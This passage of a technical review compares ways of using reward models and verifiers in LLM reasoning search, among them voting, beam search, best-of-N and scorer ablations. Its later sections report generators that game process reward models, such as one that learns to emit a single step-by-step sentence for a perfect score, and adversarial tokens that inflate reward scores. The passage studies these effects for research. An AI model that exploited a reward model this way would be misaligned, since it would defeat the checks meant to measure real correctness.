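The smaller steps are close to the reported errors, which are ±1.2 points for the plain vote, ±1.4 for the value-weighted vote and ±1.0 for guided search. The errors for the votes are the spread over 100 resampled sets of answers, and the error for guided search is the spread over three runs. If the errors are independent, the 3.5 points from weighting are about 1.9 times their combined spread, and the 2.5 points from guidance about 1.5 times, so the averages alone don't firmly establish either step. Guidance looks a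 little better when the competitions are taken separately, since guided search beat the weighted vote on all four, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. Weighting helped on three and lowered the score by 1.4 points on the fourth. Both Qwen steps are well within the errors, while the 20-point step from voting is about 12 times its spread.

Even the 20 points may not all come from agreement between answers. Up to half of the generator's responses hit the length limit, and many of those have no final answer. Unfinished responses count as wrong in the single-sample figure but are normally left out of the vote. On a question where half the responses are unfinished, returning a random finished one would double the accuracy. If that were true of every question, average accuracy would rise from 19.4% to 38.8%, almost as high as with voting. The real proportion must vary between questions, so this is only an illustration,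 but a random pick among the finished responses would be a useful extra row in the table.

### Why the order of the steps matters

Guidance adds 2.5 points when weighting is already in place. Working out what it would add before weighting requires the accuracy of guided search with a plain vote, which the paper's comparisons don't include. Suppose that accuracy were 44%. Guidance would then add 4.3 points if it came first, and weighting would add 1.7, although the final system would be the same. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not see the same benefit from guidance when they used best-of-N to select the final answer, so the value of guidance in this system evidently depends on how that answer is chosen.

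Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) report more of the combinations in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, common sense and logic, and scored candidates with the same Qwen reward model as in the table above. Their beam search generated 25 candidates per round, kept five, and returned either the highest-scoring finished answer or the majority answer.

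| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% |
| Majority vote over 5 samples | 53.0% |
| Majority vote over 25 samples | 56.2% |
| Weighted vote over 25 samples | 59.4% |
| Beam search, highest score returned | 46.0% |
| Beam search, majority answer returned | 57.0% |

There are two natural ways to get from a single sample to beam search with a vote. If voting over 25 samples comes first, it adds 8.3 points and guided search then adds 0.8. If guided search comes first, with the highest-scoring answer returned, it subtracts 1.9 points and voting then adds 11.0. If the baseline is instead a vote over five samples, which matches the number of answers the beam search finishes, guidance adds 4.0 points. All three estimates of the effect of guidance are correct, but they come from different comparisons. The 4.0 figure compares methods with equal numbers of votes, and the 0.8 figure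 compares methods with roughly equal numbers of candidates.

Together, the two studies also show that the same reward model can help more in one setting than in another. The Qwen reward model added 0.1 points to the result of voting over DeepSeek's long answers, but 3.2 points to the result of voting over 25 shorter answers from the Qwen generator. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that the long answers were too unlike the reward model's training data. The difference between the two results fits that explanation, but the benchmarks also differed.

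The averages hide a sharp difference between subjects. Returning the highest-scoring beam raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 70.6% to 77.4%, but lowered it on a science benchmark from 56.0% to 44.8%. A fully random search should match the single sample, so choosing by score did 11 points worse on the science questions than choosing at random should. Independent errors of equal size can't cause that, so the scorer must have given higher scores to something associated with wrong answers. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step that only restates the problem is correct, and so scores well, but makes no progress towards the answer. When they instead guided the same beam search with a prediction of the final outcome, accuracy on the science questions was 64.8%, and the search generated 38% fewer tokens per problem on MATH.

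### Scorers with a set error rate

Experimenters can create a scorer between random choice and oracle selection by starting with the right answers and adding errors at a known rate. This lets them change the scorer's quality by a known amount while keeping the search, the generator and the questions fixed. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) instead softens the selection, which also moves the search towards random choice but leaves the scorer's errors unchanged.

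Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, did this with a 13-billion-parameter generator that wrote database queries and short Python programs for GSM8K problems. Their artificial scorer checked each program against the right answer, then returned the true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. A mathematics program is either right or wrong, so τ equals the chance q that a correct candidate beats an incorrect one, if ties are broken at random. The 80/20 scorer in the earlier examples has τ = 0.8.

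Tree search did worse than best-of-N at τ = 0.8 and below, but it improved sharply at 0.9 and moved ahead. The paper concludes that tree search needs a scorer with at least 90% accuracy. That threshold probably isn't general, because it depends on how this particular search used the scores. The search completed each partial program several times and gave the partial program the highest score that any completion received. Taking the highest score makes errors count for more. Suppose a hopeless step gets five completions, all of them wrong. At τ = 0.8, there is a 67% chance that the scorer wrongly approves at least one, which gives the step a perfect score. Against a promising step with half of its completions right, the hopeless step loses only 65% of the time, even though the scorer is 80% accurate on whole programs. At τ = 0.9, it loses 78% of the time. Averaging the completions' scores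 instead would have preserved more information.

Later experiments don't find a single threshold either. Fadeeva and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the log-odds of real reward models' scores, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would turn a score of 0.9 into something between 0.77 and 0.96 about two thirds of the time. Accuracy generally fell as the noise grew, most of all for beam search on the science questions. Their own method was less affected. It accepts a proposed step with a probability that depends on the step's scores, instead of always keeping the best, and takes a plain vote at the end. The comparison doesn't show which of these two features made it more robust.

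Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, controlled the noise differently, by varying the number of test cases used to score each edit. A language model repeatedly edits a program, and the system keeps an edit if it scores better than the old version on a random batch of test cases. The true quality is the score on all the test cases, so the only error comes from which cases are sampled. The standard deviation of this error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so going from 4 test cases to 64 cuts it to about a quarter.

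Larger batches led to better programs after 150 steps in six of seven settings. Li also tried to predict the size of the improvement from runs that accepted edits regardless of their scores, in effect a random-choice baseline. Those predictions failed. On a bin-packing task, the search achieved 62–88% of the predicted gain when the model edited existing programs, and 109–119% when it wrote new ones. In another test, which used prompts instead of programs, the search did better than predicted. Reducing noise therefore helps fairly reliably, but the size of the gain from search can't yet be predicted from the amount of noise.

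### Adding bias instead of noise

All of these experiments add errors that are independent from one evaluation to the next, whereas a real reward model tends to repeat its mistakes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which flips test results at set rates during training, acknowledges that its random flips don't model a verifier's persistent blind spots. A search that tolerates a 20% rate of random errors could still fail with a scorer that errs only 5% of the time, if those errors all favour the same kind of wrong answer.

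*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) constructs a bias mathematically. In its example, an answer is a string of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and is valid if it contains no *c*. The generator writes each letter equally often. The scorer gives the exact chance that a partial string will end up valid, except that the score is slightly too high, say by 10%, when the string ends in *a*. The search picks each letter with a probability proportional to the generator's probability times the score.

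Every finished string is valid, just as it would be with a perfect scorer, but the search writes the letter "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, that averages 524 "a"s instead of 500, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. This shift, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the length, so a bias too small to notice in a short answer becomes obvious in a long one. A search that kept the highest-scoring of eight candidates at each position would write "a" about 96% of the time.

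The scorer in this example is flawless when measured by validity, and far better than random choice. Its bias appears only in a feature that validity doesn't measure. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a search that sometimes erases what it has just written, and they prove that this can stop errors in the step scores from building up. This correction requires a reliable score for the finished answer, so it can't fix a bias in final selection.

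### Whether the scores are informative for the right reasons

Beating a random-choice control shows that a scorer's scores correlate with success on the questions tested, but not what the scorer responds to. The value model of Wang, Zhou and colleagues was trained on labels that count running out of space as failure. It could raise accuracy by giving higher scores to sound reasoning, or to text that is likely to finish before running out of space. Guided search produced shorter responses, averaging 11,219 tokens against 12,793 for the generator alone, but sound reasoning may also be shorter, so the lengths fit both explanations.

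The paper shows three pairs of blocks in which the value model scored good reasoning above bad. In one pair, the rejected block started from a misreading of the problem but still scored 0.337. Wang, Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that serious mistakes are hard to detect in otherwise coherent text. Three selected examples can't show how often the model's scores depend on the reasoning. Repeating the random-choice comparison with a much higher length limit would be a better test. If guidance worked mainly by avoiding unfinished answers, most of its advantage over random choice should disappear.

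A tie with the random control is just as easy to misread. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a scorer that is perfectly accurate but one step late, so its score for a partial answer ignores the latest step. All possible next steps from the same text then get the same score, and a search that chooses among them does no better than chance. The search can still use the scores to recognise a bad step, but only after taking it, so it must be able to backtrack to benefit from them.

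## Experiments that keep the reward model and change the search

A real reward model, like the scorer that runs one step late, may help one search more than another. Researchers test this by keeping the generator, the reward model and the questions the same and changing only the search, so that any difference in accuracy comes from how the search uses the scores. The searches rarely generate equal amounts of text, so two with the same accuracy can use very different amounts of compute. The ranking of the searches may also change with another reward model, because a search that uses the scores at every step depends on them more than one that uses them once.

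### Best-of-eight against tree search

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared search methods on 23 sets of mathematics questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model generated the answers, and its accompanying process reward model scored them. Best-of-eight ranked complete answers by the score of their last step. Beam search kept four partial answers and drew six next steps from each. Greedy search drew six next steps and kept only the best. Monte Carlo tree search completed each new partial answer and used only the score of the finished text.

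| Method | Average accuracy | p-value against best-of-eight | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the eight answers | 79.8% | – | 82 |
| Best-of-eight | 72.7% | – | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 0.19 | 210 |
| Greedy search | 71.6% | 0.04 | 56 |
| Majority vote over eight | 71.4% | 0.01 | 82 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.99 | 894 |

The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference between two methods on each test set, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. At the usual 0.05 threshold, neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search differs significantly from best-of-eight, but they generated 2.6 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively.

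Monte Carlo tree search has the lowest accuracy and the highest p-value in the table, both because of a single test set. On MMLU-STEM, a set of four-option science and mathematics questions, it scored 31.7% against 74.0% for best-of-eight. Guessing would score 25%, so something other than weak guidance probably went wrong. On the other 22 sets, it averaged 73.0% against 72.6% for best-of-eight, scoring higher on ten, lower on ten and the same on two.

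Best-of-eight's small lead over beam search is also fragile, and is more fairly read as a tie. The 72.7% comes from the best of several methods Cinquin and colleagues tried for combining step scores into a score for the whole answer. Using the average, minimum or product of the step scores gives 72.0% to 72.2%, at most 0.3 points ahead of beam search. Two of the test sets also appear to have only 14 questions each, so one question changes the result on those sets by 7 points.

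The choice of scoring rule mattered more than the choice between these searches. Adding up the step scores lowered best-of-eight to 67.6%, below the majority vote, although the candidates and step scores were the same. A sum favours answers with many steps: ten steps rated 0.8 add up to 8, while six steps rated 0.95 add up to 5.7. The selection rule would therefore create a length bias even if the reward model had none, and an experiment that tried only this rule would have made using the reward model look worse than not using one.

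Searching harder for high-scoring steps didn't help either. When greedy search drew 20 next steps instead of six, accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2% and the number of tokens more than tripled. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps drawing next steps as long as the expected improvement in the best score exceeds a set threshold. Its two versions reached 70.5% and 71.4% accuracy. If the step scores were accurate, a more thorough search should have raised accuracy.

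Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial answer anywhere in the tree, had the worst result, at 46.0%. This result is weaker evidence about the reward model because the search reached a finished answer only 53% of the time.

### The gap to oracle selection

Coverage is 7.1 points higher than best-of-eight accuracy, a difference that *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the generation-verification gap. Oracle selection would gain 8.4 points over the majority vote, and the reward model gained 1.3 of those points.

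Multiple-choice questions inflate the gap. Eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 90% of the time, so coverage can be high even if the generator cannot solve the problem. The gap to best-of-eight is 16 to 19 points on three multiple-choice sets and averages 5.5 on the other 20 sets. A perfect judge of reasoning would reject a lucky guess, so it might not close the gap on multiple-choice sets at all.

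### Scores early in an answer

Cinquin and colleagues blame the way the reward model scores unfinished answers. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final result was about 0.5 near the end of an answer and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. If half the answers are right, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal spread, a right answer outscores a wrong one 79% of the time at a correlation of 0.5 and 71% of the time at 0.37.

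Some of that fall is unavoidable, because early steps don't settle the result. In the earlier tree example, half of all first steps were hopeless and the rest led to a correct answer 60% of the time. A perfect estimate of those chances would have a correlation of only 0.65 with the final outcome, although it could reach 1 once the answer was complete. The curve also compares different sets of answers at different depths. Solutions averaged 9.7 steps, so only the longer ones have a score ten steps before the end, and those probably come from harder questions. The lower correlation means early pruning is riskier, but it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from faults in the reward model.

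Two other papers report that a reward model's early scores predict its final scores fairly well. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found this a third of the way through an answer. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) measured the correlation between partial and final scores on 50 dialogue prompts, and it rose from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third. Neither result contradicts Cinquin and colleagues, because both papers compare a reward model's early scores with its own later scores, not with the right answer. A reward model that always scored a chatty style higher could give consistent scores from the first paragraph and still be wrong about quality.

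The scores were also less reliable on some kinds of questions. The correlation between the final score and correctness was 0.71 on MATH, which was part of the reward model's training data, but 0.36 on MMLU-STEM and 0.31 on another multiple-choice set. Training data can't fully explain the difference, since the correlation was 0.70 on SVAMP, a set of word problems the reward model had not trained on. These figures pool answers to different questions, so they may overstate how well the scores rank answers to the same question.

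### What guided search does to coverage

Guided search can miss correct answers that independent sampling would have found. Yu, Li and Wang tested this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using two 7-billion-parameter generators. They guided beam search with either a process reward model or a value model trained on final outcomes. The search sampled eight next steps for each partial answer it kept. They matched the methods by the number of finished answers, so a beam of 32 was compared with 32 independent samples even though it generated several times as much text.

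The table shows the coverage of search with the value model minus the coverage of independent sampling, in percentage points, for one generator at each of the five MATH difficulty levels.

| Finished answers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

With one finished answer, coverage is the same as accuracy, and guidance gave a clear gain over a single sample. With 32 answers, guided search did worse than sampling at every difficulty level, and the deficit was largest on the hardest problems, where search is supposed to help most. The process reward model did worse, with deficits of 12 to 44 points. The deficit on level 5 grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points when the training data for the generator and the value model left out level 5 problems.

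Yu and colleagues attribute the deficit to errors in the scores, but beam search would lose coverage even if it selected candidates at random, because its finished answers share openings. If a search kept 32 of 256 candidates at random in every round, its 32 finished answers after ten steps would come from only about six different first steps, while independent sampling would still have 32. The comparison has no random-selection control, so it can't separate the effect of shared openings from the effect of bad scores.

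They also traced the causes of failed searches, using a beam of eight and 64 candidates per round. They counted a selection failure when a round's candidates included at least one viable partial answer but the search kept no viable ones. If there were no viable candidates to keep, they counted a generation failure. Selection failures made up 77% to 89% of all failures, depending on the generator and benchmark.

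The definition of "viable" makes a high share likely. On MATH, the researchers completed each partial answer 16 times and called it viable if any completion reached the right result. A round of 64 candidates therefore had 1,024 completions, and it counted as a generation failure only if all of them failed. A partial answer with a 5% chance of success would be called viable 56% of the time, yet discarding it would hardly be a mistake. The figure is good evidence that the generator could still have solved most of these problems, but weaker evidence that a reasonable scorer would have kept the right partial answers.

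### Relying less on the scores

Yu and colleagues then had the search draw eight candidates at random, with weights proportional to e^(score/temperature), instead of keeping the eight with the highest scores. Compared with strict ranking, a temperature of 10 raised the share of rounds in which the search kept a viable candidate by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the level 5 problems outside the training data.

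A temperature of 10 makes the choice almost random. The scores estimate probabilities, so they lie roughly between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring candidate is at most about 11% more likely to be drawn than the lowest. Independent errors of equal size can't make strict ranking worse than a near-random draw, so the scorer probably made the same errors on similar steps. This is stronger evidence against the scores than the loss of coverage is, because both rules kept eight of 64 candidates.

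Another remedy was to complete each partial answer once and score the finished text with the same value model. Using that score alone raised the selection success rate by 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 on level 4 problems outside the training data, while mixing it with the partial score helped less. This fits the idea that the scorer is more reliable on finished answers. However, a single random completion also adds randomness to the ranking, and the near-random draw gained more than this remedy on both benchmarks.

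All these gains are in how often the search keeps at least one viable candidate, not in how often a user would receive a correct answer. Yu and colleagues note that coverage has the same limitation unless something such as a proof checker can identify the right answer. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues for measuring coverage, selection accuracy and the accuracy of the returned answer separately.

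Fadeeva and colleagues give an example where accuracy was higher but coverage was lower. On 100 MATH problems, a vote over independent samples was right on 76, with a coverage of 80. Beam search with step scores was right on 77, with a coverage of 78. Beam search was only one problem short of oracle selection, but this doesn't mean it selected especially well, because its finished answers were much more alike than the independent samples and gave it little to choose between.

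### No reward model, one at the end, or one throughout

The main experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues compare these three uses of a reward model. In addition to voting and beam search, they tested their own method, verifier-guided self-consistency. The generator proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability

(V · Q)^α

where V is the process reward model's estimate that the step is correct, Q is a second model's estimate that the partial answer will reach the right result, and α controls how strict the system is. With V = 0.9 and Q = 0.8, the chance of acceptance is 72% if α is 1 and about 4% if α is 10. If the system rejects five proposals in a row, it draws one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five answers independently in this way and takes a plain majority vote.

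The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, with α set to 10. The first three columns use a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family. The last column uses ReProbe, a scorer with about 20 million parameters that takes the generator's internal states as input.

| Use of the scores | Qwen | Llama | Gemma | Qwen with ReProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: vote over 25 answers | 56.2% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 55.5% |
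| At the end: weighted vote over 25 answers | 59.4% | 55.3% | 70.2% | 55.0% |
| Throughout: beam search with step scores, then a vote | 57.0% | 56.3% | 67.4% | 51.4% |
| Throughout: verifier-guided self-consistency | 63.1% | 62.5% | 69.7% | 54.9% |

The new method beat using the scores only at the end by 3.7 points with the Qwen generator and 7.2 with Llama, but was slightly behind with Gemma and with ReProbe. No method in the last column beat the plain vote, so with a weak enough scorer it was best not to use the scores. Other values of α did a little better in some columns, but choosing the best value for each column after seeing the results would favour the new method.

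The 3.7-point gain also includes the effect of a second scorer, Q, which the weighted vote doesn't use. With V alone, the new method scored 61.8%, which is 2.4 points above the weighted vote. The gain also depends on how both methods combine the step scores along an answer. It is 3.7 points when they multiply the scores, 0.6 when they use the lowest score, and 6.4 when they use the average. The new method scored higher under all three rules with this generator, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

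With V as the only scorer, the new method also scored 4.8 points higher than beam search with a vote. Both methods used the same generator and reward model and ended with a vote, so the difference comes from how each search used the scores.

### Why the same scores can help at the end and hurt on the way

A scorer has the whole argument available when choosing a final answer, but when choosing the next step during the search, it must score a partial answer without the steps that follow, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes. A promising approach and a dead end can look equally sound at that point.

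Fadeeva and colleagues also give an example of correct steps that make no progress, from a problem about a sequence in which each term is twice the previous one plus 1. The solution needs an argument about prime numbers, but beam search listed the terms one by one, up to the twenty-first, and the reward model rated nearly every step 1.000. The steps of a successful solution received 0.90, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.99, which multiply to about 0.79. A search that ranks partial answers by this product will therefore rank the list of terms above the proof.

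Such a list does much less damage if the system scores only finished answers. Most independent samples would not contain one, and a list with no final answer can't win a vote. This may partly explain why voting raised beam search's accuracy on the science questions from 44.8% to 62.1% with the same guidance. That result also makes it less clear that the guidance itself was harmful, because the beam often contained the right answer and much of the loss came from returning the candidate with the highest score.

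Changing what the scorer estimates also helped. Beam search that returned its highest-scoring answer averaged 46.0% accuracy with step correctness, 53.6% with the product of step correctness and predicted outcome, and 58.7% with predicted outcome alone. Step correctness made the guidance worse here, although it improved the final vote over independent samples.

Inconsistent scores also disrupt the search itself. In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that a scorer could give very different scores to correct solutions of the same problem, especially if the problem was hard. This matters little when the system is choosing among finished solutions, as long as one correct solution gets a high score, but during the search a low score can make the system abandon a good path for another, leaving many paths unfinished.

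They also found that searches wasted effort on steps with the same meaning, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". On GSM8K, merging such steps raised the accuracy of four search methods by 0.4 to 1.2 points and cut the tokens used by best-first search by almost two thirds. All four methods gained more, 1.6 to 2.3 points, when the searches were left unchanged and the scores were made more consistent by training the scorer differently and averaging several scorers.

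Random resampling is another way to limit the damage from a bad score. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) use a form of the sequential Monte Carlo method that Zhu and Lu analysed, with weights proportional to e^score. A partial answer rated 1 is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one rated 0, so low-scoring answers often survive. They report that as they drew more samples, accuracy improved 4 to 16 times faster than with deterministic search. But resampling isn't reliably better than using the scores only at the end. In experiments by Fadeeva and colleagues with the Qwen generator, a related method averaged 57.5%, compared with 59.4% for the weighted vote.

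### A gain over what?

Some studies report large gains from tree search while others report none, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. *ThinkBooster* (Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared a single answer, best-of-N and beam search using gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter model. Wang, Song and colleagues made the same comparison with smaller generators, and the first three rows of the table are theirs. The last two benchmarks in the table are sets of programming problems.

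| Benchmark | One answer | Best-of-N | Beam search | Gain over one answer | Gain over best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.7% | 81.9% | 82.8% | +17.1 | +0.9 |
| GSM-Plus, a variation on GSM8K | 50.0% | 63.4% | 66.9% | +16.9 | +3.5 |
| MATH-500 | 30.2% | 35.2% | 37.8% | +7.6 | +2.6 |
| GPQA | 70.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% | +2.9 | +1.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 83.5% | 85.4% | 87.8% | +4.3 | +2.4 |
| MBPP+ | 76.0% | 78.8% | 78.4% | +2.4 | −0.4 |

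On GSM8K, beam search scored 17 points higher than a single answer but less than one point higher than best-of-N. Best-of-N also draws several answers and chooses among them by score, so only the smaller difference measures the gain from using the scores during generation. Even best-of-N may not be the strongest baseline. On MATH-500, a weighted vote over the same samples scored 37.2%, only three problems out of 500 behind beam search.

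The same distinction reconciles two earlier results. Dalal and colleagues used a reward model to gain 3 to 9 points over a single sample, while Joo and Klabjan's ordinary beam search beat best-of-N by only 0.6 points on MATH-500.

Some disagreements remain even when the baselines match. Smirnov and colleagues found that beam search often did worse than best-of-N and even majority vote, but with a process reward model it was the best method on a combination of MATH-500, OlympiadBench and an English version of Chinese college entrance questions. Cinquin and colleagues used the same generator on much the same questions, and best-of-eight beat their best beam search on each of the three question sets, by 1.3 to 2.3 points. Differences that small could easily depend on the number of candidates, the sampling temperature or the rule for dividing text into steps.

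## Experiments that hide or alter what the reward model reads

A reward model normally reads the question and a candidate solution before scoring the solution. The earlier designs measure how much selection adds. To test why selection works, experimenters can change only the text the reward model reads and keep the generator, candidates and search the same. If selection works as well without some part of the text, the gain didn't depend on that part.

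A scorer can reject a solution to the pencil question that contains "3 × 12 = 35" without reading the question, because the arithmetic is wrong. The solution "12 − 10 = 2; 3 × 2 = 6" has no arithmetic error. It is wrong only because it misreads the question, so a scorer that can't see the question can't detect the mistake. Hiding the question should therefore reduce the scorer's accuracy only a little if the generator mostly makes slips in its working, and a lot if it mostly misreads questions.

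### Hiding or replacing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question, swapped it for a different one, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also cut the first half of the solution's steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

They first measured how much each change moved the scores of 32 solutions per question. Removing the question generally moved the scores least. Replacing the numbers had the largest effect of any change to the question, especially on GSM8K, and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect of any cut to the solution. These are absolute changes, so they don't show whether a score rose or fell. They also don't show whether selection suffers, because the ranking stays the same if every candidate's score falls equally.

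Rankings are more relevant. Removing the question changed the ranking least, and the match with the original ranking improved as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 32. Average rank correlation tends to rise with the number of items anyway, so this improvement may not show greater consistency with more candidates, as Xu and colleagues conclude. If two sets of normally distributed scores have a true correlation of 0.9, the expected rank correlation is 0.78 with 4 candidates and 0.88 with 32.

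The best-of-N experiments test selection directly, and the table gives their average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model generated 16 candidates for the two Skywork process reward models, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 8 for the other two reward models.

| What the reward model reads | Qwen, Skywork 1.5B | Qwen, Skywork 7B | Llama, outcome reward model | Llama, process reward model |
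|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 65.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Wrong question and solution | 65.4% | 64.5% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The last two figures in the Skywork 7B column are means of the four benchmark scores. The averages Xu and colleagues report, 64.5% and 64.7%, don't match those scores.

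Over the six combinations of Skywork model and number of candidates, hiding the question removed about a quarter of an average gain of two points. With the smaller model, it removed 0.4 points of a 2.1-point gain when there were 16 candidates, and 0.9 points of a 1.8-point gain when there were four. Effects this small are hard to measure, and on MATH-500 the smaller model did slightly better without the question for every number of candidates.

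The Llama generator gives a better test because selection adds 8 to 10 points there. Hiding the question removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained with the outcome reward model and 1.9 of the 8.2 gained with the process reward model, again roughly a quarter.

Giving the reward models a wrong question lowered accuracy much more than giving them no question. With the Llama generator, a wrong question removed the whole gain and left accuracy at about the level of a random pick. A reward model that ignored the question would do equally well with the right one, a wrong one or none, so these models use the question when they have it. Without it, they seem to infer most of what they need from the solution.

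### Consistency or correctness

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, not whether it correctly solves the problem. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, partly because solutions often repeat the question. For example, one Llama solution reprinted in *From Curiosity to Caution* starts by listing the facts of a word problem, including that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah, but then takes half of David's amount. A careful reader could catch this mistake without seeing the question.

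Internal consistency is also real evidence of correctness, since a solution that contradicts itself is usually wrong. Suppose 30% of candidates are correct and three quarters of the wrong ones contain an error that is visible in the working. A perfect checker that can't see the question rejects every candidate with a visible error and picks at random from the rest. With eight candidates, it is right 63% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick and 94% for a perfect checker that can see the question. It therefore keeps about half of the gain without any bias or guesswork. The conclusion needs a comparison with how well a perfect checker would do on the real candidates without the question, which the experiment doesn't provide.

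If anything, the test with changed numbers supports the opposite conclusion. If the question says that Jeff lives 8 miles from work and the solution uses 3, the solution is wrong and its score should fall. Xu and colleagues treat the large change in scores as a sign that the reward model depends on consistency, but a correct solution has to be consistent with the question. They measured how new numbers affect scores, but not how they affect best-of-N results. Those results would have been hard to interpret, because new numbers in the question can make every candidate wrong.

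Results from deleting steps are harder to interpret. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to similar tests of whether a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Deleting a step removes information and disrupts the argument, so either could explain a changed result. They shuffle the steps instead, which keeps the content of each one. The same objection applies to reward models, which can't check deleted steps.

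The rows with half a solution are still useful because a reward model that reads only the first half is in the same position as it is midway through a tree search. With the Llama generator, halfway scores kept 7.8 of 10.4 points and 4.9 of 8.2. With the Qwen generator, they kept 0.2 of 2.1 and 1.1 of 3.0. So early scores can contain much of the information that final selection uses, but how much varies greatly between generators.

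### Edits that should not change the score

Another version of the test rewrites a solution without changing its mathematics. The score should stay the same, so any change shows that the reward model is responding to style. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to make such edits, along with others that should lower the score. It measured the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two 7-billion-parameter process reward models.

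| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wording | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| New order within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| New numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the solution | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Different question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | Debatable | −0.07 | −0.20 |

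The scores barely moved when the style changed but moved a lot when the numbers did. Tiwari and colleagues still describe the models as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers, mainly because the models missed many of the other errors. Some of those errors are debatable. In the published example of an unfounded assumption, the solution adds that two numbers are both greater than 20 and then carries on as before, which a grader might reasonably overlook. The results for a different question are also unclear, because the paper's text describes a typical drop of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen, but the averages in the table don't match.

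The evidence that fluency raises scores is stronger under heavy optimisation. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator to maximise the score of the smaller Skywork model. The score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy on the training problems peaked at 3–4%. On new problems, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording the solutions lowered it to 0.472. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this drop, 43% of the increase, to style. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for better mathematics to explain most of it.

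Training against the Qwen model produced a different failure. The generator learned to write only one sentence, saying it would solve the problem step by step. This received a perfect score because it contained no error. Best-of-N applies far less optimization pressure than training and can only pick from what the generator already writes, so these results identify weaknesses but don't measure how often search exploits them.

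Tiwari and colleagues attacked reward models directly by searching for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. On eight solutions to new problems, the tokens raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were typically formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore". The same attack raised the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score by only 0.06 and didn't raise the Qwen model's score.

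In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a clearer preference for length. They lengthened individual steps by repeating text or having a language model pad them, and process reward models scored the longer versions higher. This seems to conflict with the table, where extra words had a near-zero effect. But repeating whole passages is a cruder change than adding a few words. Tiwari and colleagues also scored whole solutions by their last or weakest step, which can hide a change in the other steps. And a small average effect can still decide a best-of-N selection if the top candidates' scores are close.

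### Biases that could carry a gain

A biased preference can raise accuracy if the preferred feature correlates with correct answers, as in the earlier example of a scorer that ranks only by length. Researchers have found many biased preferences, but they have measured most of them on general-purpose reward models, not on process reward models.

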